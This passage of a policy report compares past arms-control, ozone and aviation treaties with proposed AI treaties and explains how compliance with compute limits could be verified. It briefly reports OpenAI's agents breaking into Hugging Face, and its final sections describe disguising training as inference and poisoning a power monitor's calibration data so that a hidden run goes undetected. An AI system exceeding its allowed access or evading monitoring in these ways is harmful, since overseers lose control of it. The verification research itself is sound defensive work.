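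The proposed science body could help govern AI by giving the convention a regular way to examine tools such as the protein design software whose designs got past DNA screening in Microsoft's study. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues that new measures must cover AI-enabled risks as well as threats to agriculture and materiel.

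In December 2024 the General Assembly asked governments whether an international agency for biological safety and security would be feasible, according to the UN. In September 2025 President Trump told the Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. He did not explain how AI would distinguish legal from illegal work when the two can look the same, a problem the United States had identified in 2001.

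### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that companies once used widely in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their production and use of the main CFCs by 1999. Every UN member has since joined the protocol.

The protocol's most unusual feature is that members can bring forward the deadline for a gas already on the list by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The change binds every member, including those that voted against it, without further ratification. In practice, members have made these changes by consensus. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in developed countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Adding a new gas to the list still requires an amendment,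 which binds only the states that ratify it.

Developing countries had until 2010 to phase out CFCs. A fund created in 1990 pays the extra cost of changing their factories, and has approved more than four billion dollars. Rich countries supply the money, but developing countries have an equal number of seats on the committee that spends it. The protocol also restricts trade in the gases, and in some products that contain them, with countries that have not joined. A country that stayed out would have found it hard to buy CFCs from members or sell refrigerators to them.

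Members report what they produce, import and export. If a country misses a target, a committee of ten members tries to find out why and recommends a plan. A country can also report itself, as Russia did in 1995 because it could not meet the 1996 deadline. Other members agreed to a new timetable with limits on Russian exports, donors helped pay to close the factories, and production ended in 2000. The members can also issue a caution or suspend a country's privileges under the protocol, including its trading rights. This approach encourages honest reporting because a government that admits a problem can expect help.

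Formal disputes can go to arbitration or the ICJ if the states involved have accepted this in advance. Otherwise, one side can request conciliation. These procedures have hardly mattered, because members have dealt with their problems through the committee.

Secret production was a difficult case for the ozone regime. In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka, a scientist at a US government agency, reported in *Nature* that emissions of the gas CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries had reported almost no production for years. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam companies that admitted using the gas. In 2019 another team used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40% to 60% of the increase, and possibly more, to eastern China.

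China tightened its enforcement, and global emissions had largely returned to their earlier level by 2019. The members' own reports had not revealed the violation. Scientists found it because CFC-11 stays in the air for about fifty years and is detectable far from its source. They were also lucky to have monitoring stations close enough to locate the emissions, which many parts of the world lack.

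Members of the Montreal Protocol have ended about 99% of the production and use of the ozone-destroying gases it controls. If they maintain these cuts, scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040.

### Aviation

The Chicago Convention of 1944 created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which now has 193 members and sets technical standards in areas such as pilot licensing and aircraft safety. A government that can't or won't apply a standard must tell ICAO how its own rules differ. Members must also keep the convention's general obligations, such as refraining from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight (Article 3 *bis*).

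Since 1999 ICAO has regularly audited how well governments supervise aviation. It examines national regulators and leaves them to inspect airlines. In 2015 an audit found serious weaknesses in Thailand's supervision, and Japan and South Korea responded by stopping Thai airlines from adding flights. Thailand reorganised its regulator and rechecked its airlines, and ICAO lifted its warning in 2017. ICAO did not need to impose a penalty itself, because other countries controlled access to airports that Thai airlines wanted to use.

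#### A council that acts as a judge

Under Article 84, ICAO's 36-member Council decides disputes about the convention when the parties can't settle them by negotiation. Either side can appeal to the ICJ or to an arbitral tribunal. The Council's members are governments, so their representatives take instructions from home. The ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 14 July 2020* (2020) says that the power to settle disputes does not make the Council a judicial institution in the proper sense.

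That judgment arose after Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft in 2017. They argued that the Council could not hear Qatar's complaint because the real quarrel went far beyond aviation. The ICJ rejected this argument and held that the Council may decide an aviation dispute that is part of a wider conflict, and may consider other questions when it must to reach a decision. The same reasoning would help a technical AI agency, since most serious AI disputes between rival powers would also involve other issues.

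#### Flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a Russian-made Buk missile hit Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, where Russian-backed separatists were fighting the Ukrainian army, and killed all 298 people on board. Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia before the ICAO Council in March 2022. A year later the Council ruled that it had jurisdiction, as the Australian government announced in *ICAO Council Decision on Jurisdiction in MH17 Legal Proceedings* (Wong and Dreyfus, 2023).

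Russia left the proceedings in June 2024 and called them a "farce", according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia leaves debate between Australia and Netherlands in case about MH17 downing* (2024). The Council continued without it and found on 12 May 2025 that Russia had broken its obligations. ICAO says this was the first time in its history that the Council had decided the merits of a dispute between members. The Council gave its reasons on 30 June. TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation* reports Russia as saying that the Council also told it to negotiate reparations with Australia and the Netherlands.

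Russia denies responsibility and refuses to recognise the decision, but it appealed to the ICJ on 18 September 2025. Its main argument is that the Council had no authority over a missile fired in an armed conflict, because Article 89 says the convention does not affect the "freedom of action" of the states involved in a war. In case that argument fails, Russia also disputes the evidence, the standard of proof and the finding that the conduct was its own, according to the American Society of International Law.

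The Council took a narrower view of the war clause. It reasoned that a state does not break Article 3 *bis* if its use of force complies with the UN Charter or if it fights in accordance with international humanitarian law. An army that shot down an airliner in breach of those rules could therefore still be responsible under the convention. Pezzano (2026), in *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention?*, goes further and argues that a state that starts a war of aggression should not benefit from the clause at all. He accepts that this argument would be hard to apply to MH17, because no authoritative body has found that Russia was the aggressor in eastern Ukraine in 2014.

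The Council's reading seems more sensible, since missiles are most likely to hit airliners near a war. But the text is old and vague enough to give Russia a serious argument. States drafting an AI treaty could avoid the same dispute by stating whether it covers accidents caused by armed forces during a conflict.

According to Prime's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026), Russia filed its written arguments on 29 June 2026, and the case was still pending in November, when Russia's foreign ministry said it would expose bias in the investigations. The ICJ's *Iran files an application against Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom* (2025) records that Iran has also appealed against a Council decision, in a case brought by Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain. That case concerns the Ukrainian airliner that Iranian forces shot down in January 2020.

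The families of the MH17 victims waited almost eleven years for a finding and have received no reparations from Russia. But a clause agreed in 1944 required Russia, a permanent member of the Security Council, to answer a case about a military act, and Russia could not use its veto to stop the case. Australia has no such clause to use against the United States over the Medicare breach.

### What went with success?

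| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Ozone | Aviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main obligation | Destroy chemical weapons and never make or use them | Never make or keep biological weapons | Phase out listed gases by set dates | Apply common standards; use no weapons against airliners |
| Checking | Declarations and inspections | Voluntary openness, with no inspectorate | National reports; independent scientists measure the air | Audits of national regulators |
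| Disputes | Requests to explain, challenge inspection, referral to the UN | Consultation or a complaint to the Security Council | A committee that helps first; conciliation | ICAO Council, then the ICJ or arbitration |
| Hard case | Syria's hidden weapons and repeated attacks | Russia's complaint of 2022 | Secret production of CFC-11 | Flight MH17 |
| Result | Declared stocks destroyed, but Syria cooperated only after Assad fell | No investigation | Emissions fell again within about a year of the discovery | Finding against Russia, now under appeal |

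The ozone agreement did best. It covered chemicals with few producers and available substitutes, outsiders could detect breaches, and members clearly benefited. The biological convention, for which these conditions were weakest, did worst at handling suspected breaches. The comparison does not prove what makes a treaty work, because four cases are too few to separate the effect of one condition from the others. Some conditions were also partly results of the treaty, since chemical companies invested more in substitutes for CFCs once governments had set limits.

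Success also means different things in the four cases. Few governments appear to have biological weapons, despite the convention's weak procedures, perhaps because such weapons are hard to control on a battlefield. The landmine treaty greatly reduced stockpiles, although it has no inspectorate and the largest military powers have not joined. The four conditions are best used as questions to ask about AI.

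#### Few producers

DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, so governments could change much of the market by regulating a few companies. Similarly, only a few companies make the most advanced AI chips or train the largest models, but regulating those companies would do little about open models that people have already downloaded.

#### Substitutes

Manufacturers could make refrigerators with other gases, and most armies could give up chemical weapons without becoming much weaker. AI is harder to give up. A company that gave up its most capable general model would have nothing equally useful to replace it, and armies facing heavy jamming have no good substitute for autonomous drones. Narrower limits have better prospects. A hospital does not need a model that can design pathogens, so it would lose little from a rule that removed this ability.

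#### Observable breaches

CFC-11 can be detected in the air, sarin leaves traces in soil and blood, and nobody can hide the loss of an airliner. AI development is only partly visible to outsiders. The largest data centres are conspicuous, but a dangerous change to a model may leave no sign outside the company, and OpenAI itself took weeks to notice the Medicare breach.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) reports that recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The figures come from an OECD monitor that counts only incidents reported in the news, so part of the rise is probably due to greater press interest.

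#### Benefits for members

Thailand reformed its aviation regulator because its airlines wanted to fly abroad, and poorer countries could phase out CFCs with funding from richer ones. The chemical convention also restricts sales of certain chemicals to countries that haven't joined. An AI agreement could offer members chips, access to models or help with testing. Most countries lack these things, so the offer could give them a good reason to join and comply. It is much harder to see what the United States and China would gain, apart from limits on each other.

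Trade limits would be especially sensitive. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in work published by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, criticise existing controls on technology exports as part of a "zero-sum game mindset". China would probably see new US-led limits the same way. Any country could escape the Montreal Protocol's trade limits by joining and following its rules. Limits on AI chips would need a similar offer to persuade rivals to join.

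## What agreements and agencies have been proposed for advanced AI, and who would settle disputes under them?

The chemical, biological, ozone and aviation agreements each give members a procedure to follow when they suspect another member of breaking the rules. A treaty on advanced AI, meaning general-purpose systems at or near the highest level of capability, would need a much faster one. Researchers and campaigners have written several proposals since 2023. None has legal force, and they differ widely on who should judge a suspected breach.

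### A draft to stop the development of superintelligence

The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that believes AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles and a commentary. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The agreement would ban building it until researchers knew how to control it, which might take decades.

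Nobody can reliably predict how dangerous a model will be before training it, so the draft limits the compute that goes into training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP):

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal. For further training of an existing model, the limit is 10²³.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a state must report the run in advance and open the code and data to review. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing.
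- Below 10²² FLOP, no approval is necessary.

Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the draft agreement would allow. People could keep using existing models, but any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

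An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would run the agreement and act only by consensus. A technical body would track chips and review training runs. Its director-general could change a limit immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Other states could join and recommend amendments, but the two Council members could amend the agreement without the others' consent.

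*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is another version of the same text, with a larger Council and different voting rules. It is on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a 2025 book by two of MIRI's leaders.

### A secret training run, day by day

Article XI of the MIRI draft deals with disputes, including accusations of cheating. Suppose that neither State A nor State B is on the Council. A's satellites detect unusual heat from a warehouse in B, and an engineer who has left the site tells A about an unapproved training run. If everyone acted quickly, the dispute might go like this:

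- Day 0: A notifies B, the director-general and the Council.
- Day 2: B has acknowledged the notice, for which it had 36 hours.
- Day 5: B's explanation is due. Its government says the warehouse produces weather forecasts.
- Day 6: A asks for a challenge inspection, and the Council agrees the same day.
- Day 7: B must admit the inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's call. Until then, others may watch the site, and officials from a party may search people and vehicles leaving it.
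- Day 10: The inspectors report undeclared chips and a run above the limit.
- Day 12: The Council finds a violation. It can demand more monitoring, make B give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which may include military force.

Only the 36 hours, the five days and the 24 hours come from the draft. The Council has no deadline for either of its decisions, so the case could stall before or after the inspection. Both states have to approve the inspection team, so B could also object to individual inspectors. A list agreed in advance would limit these objections. A could save time by requesting an inspection on day 0, since Article X requires only credible information.

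The drafters halved the chemical weapons convention's ten-day limit because digital developments spread quickly, and they thought that even five days might be too long, according to If Anyone Builds It. That depends on the size of the site, because

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of full speed)

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At half speed, 1,000 of them would take about 23 days to reach the legal limit, so the inspectors would arrive during the run. With 10,000 chips, the run would pass the limit in a little over two days, before B had to explain anything. But the limit is deliberately low. A run a hundred times the limit would occupy the same 10,000 chips for nearly eight months, which would give the Council enough time to act if it wanted to.

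#### If the accused sits on the Council

If the United States accused China, or China accused the United States, the accused would still have to explain itself within five days. But an inspection needs the Council's consensus, and the draft does not require a member to recuse itself when it is the suspect. The accused could refuse the inspection and then block any finding against itself. It could protect an ally in the same way, so the procedure would work best against the countries least able to build superintelligence.

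Scher and colleagues partly allow for this. The United States and China would each run their own intelligence effort and receive everything the technical body learned, so each could judge the other's conduct for itself. The American and Soviet missile treaties also had no neutral judge. But the accusing country would want a ruling that other governments accepted as impartial before asking them to impose sanctions, and it would still not have one.

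In the *If Anyone Builds It* version, the Council's fifteen members are the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. Eight votes can approve an inspection and no member has a veto, so a great power could be outvoted. That is fairer to the accuser, but it would make the treaty harder for the United States and China to accept.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule than either version, because its challenge inspections go ahead unless a large majority of its Council votes to stop them. MIRI's draft is modelled on that convention but reverses this default, so an inspection needs the Council's approval. Under the convention's rule, an accused country on a two-member Council could not block an inspection alone. The draft already caps inspections at twenty a year in each country, which would limit their use for harassment.

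#### Would the case reach a court?

The commentary notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention encourages states to refer cases to the International Court of Justice, but Article XI itself does not mention the court. Referral requires both states' agreement, so a cheating government could decline. The court would also be too slow to stop a training run.

International judges can rule faster when the question is narrow. The law of the sea tribunal in Hamburg normally takes about a month to decide whether a country must release a foreign ship it has detained. An AI treaty could set up a standing panel of arbitrators, some of them engineers, to decide within days whether a site must admit inspectors. The MIRI draft has no such panel. Governments might accept one more readily than a court with power over the whole treaty.

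### Protective actions

Article XII would let a single party use sabotage or military force against a project aimed at superintelligence. The party would need "credible evidence" but not the Council's permission. It could act against another party, a state that never joined or a private group. It could, for example, launch cyberattacks, seize chips or destroy data centres. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try other means, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council.

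Under the article, the action must be necessary and proportionate, and the state must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The state may not annex territory or overthrow a government. In return, the other parties promise not to retaliate or treat the action as aggression. The Council reviews the action afterwards and can penalise a state that exceeded these limits.

The draft's legal basis for using force is weak. It relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments also accept force against an attack that is about to happen, but few accept it against a danger that might develop later. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. A training run is not an armed attack, however dangerous the finished model might be. Parties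 could promise not to complain about a strike, but the Charter takes priority over other treaties, and states outside the agreement would keep all their rights. The Security Council could authorise force against those states, unless a permanent member vetoed it.

The definitions could also be abused. Under Article II, unauthorised training above the limit counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a company that miscounted its compute could expose its country to action under Article XII. Bombing the company's data centre would presumably fail the tests of necessity and proportionality, but the attacking state would be the first to apply those tests. If that state were the United States or China, it could also block an unfavourable review.

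Scher and colleagues reply that states will protect themselves whatever a treaty says, and that an explicit clause deters cheating and lets the drafters set limits. They are probably right about deterrence. But one of their precedents is the American and Israeli bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and inspectors have since been unable to confirm what happened to Iran's enriched uranium. An attack on a data centre might likewise destroy some chips and end outside access to the rest.

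Members could also take protective actions against a state that leaves the agreement. Article XV requires a departing state to give a year's notice and to surrender or disable its large chip clusters during that time. This is meant to prevent a repeat of what happened when North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its nuclear technology. But a government determined to build superintelligence would probably keep its chips, and the other members would then have to choose between imposing sanctions, using force and letting it leave with them.

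### Can the draft keep up, and would other countries accept it?

Better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by roughly a factor of three each year, according to figures that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a legal training run in three years could match one that uses 27 times as much compute today. They therefore want to restrict research and let the director-general change limits overnight. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that a new method needing little compute could defeat the whole agreement.

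The draft also does little about capable models that already exist. Controlling those would require supervising how people use AI, which the drafters consider more invasive and give as a reason to stop early. Eight months after they published the draft, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so governments may already need some of the controls the drafters hoped to avoid.

Another objection is that tracking researchers and concentrating chips would help authoritarian governments. The drafters answer that if a company built a controllable superintelligence, one to ten people might end up in charge of it, which would be a far worse concentration of power. They would also limit inspectors' powers and have several countries oversee them. This answer will mainly persuade people who already think superintelligence is likely, because anyone else would be accepting certain surveillance for a speculative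 benefit.

Smaller countries would have good reason to resent the two-member Council. The drafters argue that no agreement can work without the United States and China, and that a small Council can decide quickly and add members later. They expect other countries to join for security and access to supervised AI, or under pressure from sanctions. This may be a realistic view of power, but those countries would be signing a treaty that two other governments can rewrite. Amendments could instead require majorities of both developed and developing countries, as the Montreal Protocol does for faster cuts to the chemicals it controls. That would give smaller countries some protection without slowing inspections.

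The drafters concede that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to accept such an agreement, so they outline a gradual route. It would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Next would come secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs, and finally binding limits. The channel for AI incidents that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 resembles one of the early steps.

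### Compute caps, a joint laboratory and the power to pause

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an earlier draft, uses the same limit of 10²⁴ FLOP but applies it to possessing and using models as well as training them. On most estimates, that would have forced OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4, which was already on sale. Governments would have to regulate developers above 10²¹ FLOP. The parties would review the limits at least once a year in Geneva and negotiate in good faith to create an agency to enforce the treaty.

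Under Miotti's dispute clause, the parties consult each other and settle the dispute by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose. In the warehouse case, State A could report its suspicions to the Security Council on day 0, but it could not make State B accept an inspection, a mediator or a tribunal.

| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It | Miotti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Council of the United States and China, which can expand | Council of fifteen states | Each party, until an agency exists |
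| Challenge inspection | Consensus | Eight of fifteen votes | Parties promise to negotiate a procedure |
| Time to explain | Five days | Five days | No deadline |
| Changing the limits | Director-general at once; Council approval after 30 days | Director-general at once; Council majority after 30 days | Review at least once a year |
| Response to a breach | Loss of hardware, sanctions, protective actions | Same | Report to the Security Council |
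| Disputes | Executive Council | Executive Council | Any peaceful means the parties choose |

Some proposals would move the most dangerous work to an international laboratory instead of banning it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several of them. Under the Treaty on AI Safety and Cooperation, which Tolga Bilge proposed in 2023, only a joint laboratory could develop models using more than 10²³ FLOP, and even that laboratory could not exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Sharing the laboratory would weaken the motive to race. But a system that nobody knows how to control is dangerous whoever owns it, so the joint laboratory would need limits as strict as those on a company.

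Scholefield and colleagues propose a less restrictive Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers whose models exceed a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Several countries, including Britain, Japan and Singapore, already have such institutes, so the network would be quicker to set up than a new agency.

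It is hard to decide when a risk is unacceptable. Britain's institute has said that tests cannot currently certify a system as safe. If British experts wanted a pause and American experts did not, the treaty would need a rule about whose view prevailed. It would also matter who had the burden of proof. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide evidence that a model is safe, in which case doubtful results would lead to a pause. The researcher Righetti assumes that governments will have to show danger, and recommends tests convincing enough to do so, such as a controlled trial of whether AI enables non-experts to make a biological weapon. Such a trial would be slow, but it would give arbitrators much better evidence than a model's score on a biology quiz.

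### Certifying countries

In 2023 a group led by the political scientist Robert Trager proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify countries rather than companies or models. A country would qualify if its own regulation of civilian AI met international standards. Other members could ban imports of goods made with AI from an uncertified country and stop selling it advanced chips. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the group suggested 10²⁴ FLOP as the threshold for regulation.

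The proposal to certify countries resembles ICAO's audits of national aviation regulators. Members of an AI organisation could restrict trade with a country that failed certification without waiting for the Security Council, much as Japan and South Korea restricted Thai airlines. But these restrictions would be harder to enforce than those on airlines, because airport officials know where an aircraft comes from, while customs officers can't tell which AI model helped to design a car. Refusing to certify the United States or China would also hurt the countries that buy from them.

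Certification would probably produce two kinds of dispute. A country denied certification would want an independent appeal, since its rivals might have influenced the decision. If importing countries then banned its goods, it could complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO), and those countries would have to justify the ban under exceptions in trade law, such as those for security or health. A treaty could reduce the risk of conflicting rulings by specifying which body decides first.

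### The World Internet Conference proposal

A group led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh for the World Internet Conference proposed putting the UN at the centre of AI governance. Its report came out in November 2025 and appeared as a preprint a year later. The General Assembly would authorise a new platform to coordinate existing UN bodies, set standards and exercise some oversight. International conventions would gradually introduce binding duties. In an emergency, countries could jointly suspend risky experiments, halt the use of a model or freeze funds.

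The group also wants binding mediation and arbitration for governments, companies, researchers and the public. Mediation is not binding, so this presumably means arbitration would follow if mediation failed. One of its models is the York–Antwerp Rules, under which the owners of a ship and its cargo share the cost when the crew sacrifices some property to save the rest. The principle could be useful for AI. If one company stopped a training run because of a danger that threatened everyone, other companies could help pay for the loss.

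Its main model is WTO dispute settlement. A panel reports on a complaint, and the members adopt the report unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. If the loser does not comply, the winner can get permission to restrict trade with it. This process would suit a dispute over chips or market access but would work poorly in the warehouse case, because WTO cases usually take more than a year and higher tariffs would not make a dangerous model safe. Only governments can bring WTO cases, so companies and the public would need a different forum. The WTO's appeals body has also been unable to hear cases since 2019.

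The appendix listing the group's mechanisms gives no voting rule or deadline for any of them. Governments could therefore endorse the plan without agreeing on who could order a halt, a question the MIRI draft does address.

### A framework convention with later protocols

A framework convention is a treaty in which states agree on aims, institutions and procedures, and leave detailed limits to later protocols. A group led by Duncan Cass-Beggs proposed one for AI in 2024. As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, an international laboratory would develop models whose risk exceeded a "tolerable" level, and development would stop above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safety and control measures existed. These levels are qualitative, so they would not go out of date as quickly as a FLOP limit, but governments could keep disputing whether a model had reached them.

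The ozone agreements show how well a framework convention followed by protocols can work. States signed the framework convention in Vienna in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol, which set specific limits and deadlines, two and a half years later. The Vienna convention's dispute clause also applies to its protocols unless they provide otherwise, so negotiators did not have to write a new clause for each protocol. An AI framework convention could likewise include rules on arbitration and provisional measures that would apply to later protocols, before anyone knew what limits those protocols would set.

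Climate negotiations were much slower. The framework convention dates from 1992, but the first protocol with binding targets took effect only in 2005. A similar delay for AI could leave governments with only a secretariat and annual conferences while companies trained many new generations of models. States could reduce this risk by negotiating the first protocol alongside the framework, perhaps on a subject such as reporting serious incidents, which divides them less than a general compute limit.

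### Criminal liability for individuals

All these proposals mainly put duties on states. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments also explore personal liability. Governments could widen the definition of crimes against humanity in the Rome Statute of 1998, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), to cover a researcher who deliberately seeks to develop superintelligence at humanity's expense.

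The wording would be hard to apply. Most researchers who want to build superintelligence believe that it would benefit people, and a prosecutor would have to show otherwise. A fair criminal law also has to make clear in advance what is forbidden, which is difficult for something that has never existed. Narrower offences would be more practical, such as knowingly training a model above a legal limit, hiding chips from inspectors or punishing a whistleblower.

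The ICC could try few of the relevant people. It can try individuals but not companies. It can normally act only if the crime happened in a member state or the suspect is a citizen of one, and the United States and China have not joined. An amendment adding a new crime would not cover acts committed by nationals of members that refused to accept it, or on those members' territory. The Security Council can refer other cases to the court, but the United States and China can each veto a referral.

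A treaty could instead require every party to make these acts crimes under its own law and to prosecute suspects or extradite them. The MIRI draft does part of this by obliging governments to penalise banned research. The UN convention against torture, which also has a clause that sends disputes to the ICJ, shows how a court could enforce the duty to prosecute or extradite. Belgium used that clause to sue Senegal for failing to try Hissène Habré, the former dictator of Chad, who was living in Senegal. In 2012 the ICJ ordered Senegal to prosecute him without further delay or extradite him, and in 2016 a special court in Dakar sentenced him to life in prison.

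## How could an international body tell whether an AI agreement was being broken?

In the imagined dispute over State B's warehouse, the inspectors took three days to report undeclared chips and an illegal training run. Inspectors can count chips fairly easily once they are inside the building, but working out what the chips have been computing is much harder, especially if the government claims they were used for weather forecasting.

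### Evidence that both sides accept

A government convinced by its own satellite image or intercepted message often can't show the original to a tribunal without revealing its methods, and the accused can call it a forgery. Other countries would be right to hesitate before imposing sanctions based on such evidence, particularly after the false American and British claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. A council or tribunal would be in a stronger position if the evidence came from instruments and procedures that both sides had approved before the dispute.

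*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that a state's declared activities are what it says they are, and that it has no undeclared ones in either known or hidden data centres. A treaty could also make refusing an inspection a violation in itself, so that a tribunal would only have to decide whether the state had refused.

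Evidence of a banned training run might be undeclared chips, electricity records that don't match the declared work, or saved copies of a partly trained model. Proof of a banned use of an AI system would have to come mainly from records of what people asked the system to do and what it did. For a banned weapon, a tribunal would need the weapon's software and some record of who chose the target.

### How long would 16 chips take?

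The MIRI draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval above 10²² FLOP and leaves clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If training uses half of that speed:

16 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

10²² ÷ (7.9 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.26 million seconds, or about 15 days

10²⁴ ÷ (7.9 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 126 million seconds, or about four years

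Scher and colleagues give half these times, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast. Under either assumption, someone with 16 chips could reach the lower threshold within about two weeks but would need years to reach the banned level.

The rule is weaker for further training of existing models, because 16 chips could reach the 10²³ FLOP limit in about five months, or ten weeks with 8-bit numbers. A group could therefore break that limit without owning any chips that the treaty monitors.

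To stop people from splitting a large cluster into small ones, the draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, share a very fast connection or work on the same task. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a ban would probably push violators towards covert, widely distributed training.

### Tracking chips from the factory

TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, three firms make the specialised memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could count chips at the factory and follow them through packaging and shipping to a declared data centre. They would also have to cover China's growing domestic chip industry.

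Under the draft, governments would have 120 days to move existing large clusters into declared sites and register them. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction, so nobody could hide working chips by reporting them as broken.

Existing chips are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), who use these figures in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect that investigators could trace many of the others, but that roughly a million might remain unaccounted for.

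### Finding hidden data centres

A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a fairly small building. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which software examined satellite images and found every data centre above 10 megawatts, but missed all four smaller ones.

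Electricity records have similar limits, because cryptocurrency mines and smelters, like data centres, use nearly the same amount of power day and night.

The table shows the chance of finding a site and how quickly that site could exceed each of two possible limits, assuming the same speed as before. The second limit, 10²⁷ FLOP, comes from two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review.

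| H100s at the site | Chance of finding it | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very good; hard to conceal | 6 hours | 8 months |
| 10,000 | Good, unless the owner takes care to hide it | 2.3 days | 6.4 years |
| 1,000 | Poor | 23 days | 64 years |
| 100 | Very poor | 8 months | 640 years |

So a site too small for satellites to find reliably could break the stricter limit within weeks. The looser limit would be much easier to enforce but would allow training runs a thousand times larger.

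### Monitoring what the chips do

The draft provides for inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic at declared sites. Inspectors could also repeat some of the declared work to see whether they got the same result. They could require slow cables between chips, because training a model needs much more communication between chips than running a finished one. If these measures did not give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

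Software on a chip already reports the chip's power use and temperature, but the operator controls that software and could replay old readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped an external sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. Their software used five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other tasks to distinguish training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy. Training is recognisable partly because power use dips briefly when the chip updates the model.

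They also tried four ways of disguising training as inference. Their detector caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, even though it had not been trained on the one being tested. The fourth hid small updates among long stretches of inference, and the detector caught it only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

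Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a monitor that learns what permitted work looks like and flags anything else, so it needs no examples of cheating. It caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

But the monitor was easy to sabotage. Adding about 90 seconds of training to roughly 28 minutes of the recordings used to set the alarm level completely hid one disguised training run. The monitor gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise these recordings as closely as the later monitoring.

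Both experiments used a single chip, and Kimpson's model was tiny by current standards. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models the problem for a whole building. Training repeats a cycle about once a second, which should leave a rhythm in the building's power use, but the electrical equipment between the chips and the meter can filter that rhythm out.

Reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily, could be hard to recognise as training even if developers don't try to disguise it. It alternates long periods of inference with short updates to the model, much like the pattern that was hardest to detect.

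### Whistleblowers and national intelligence

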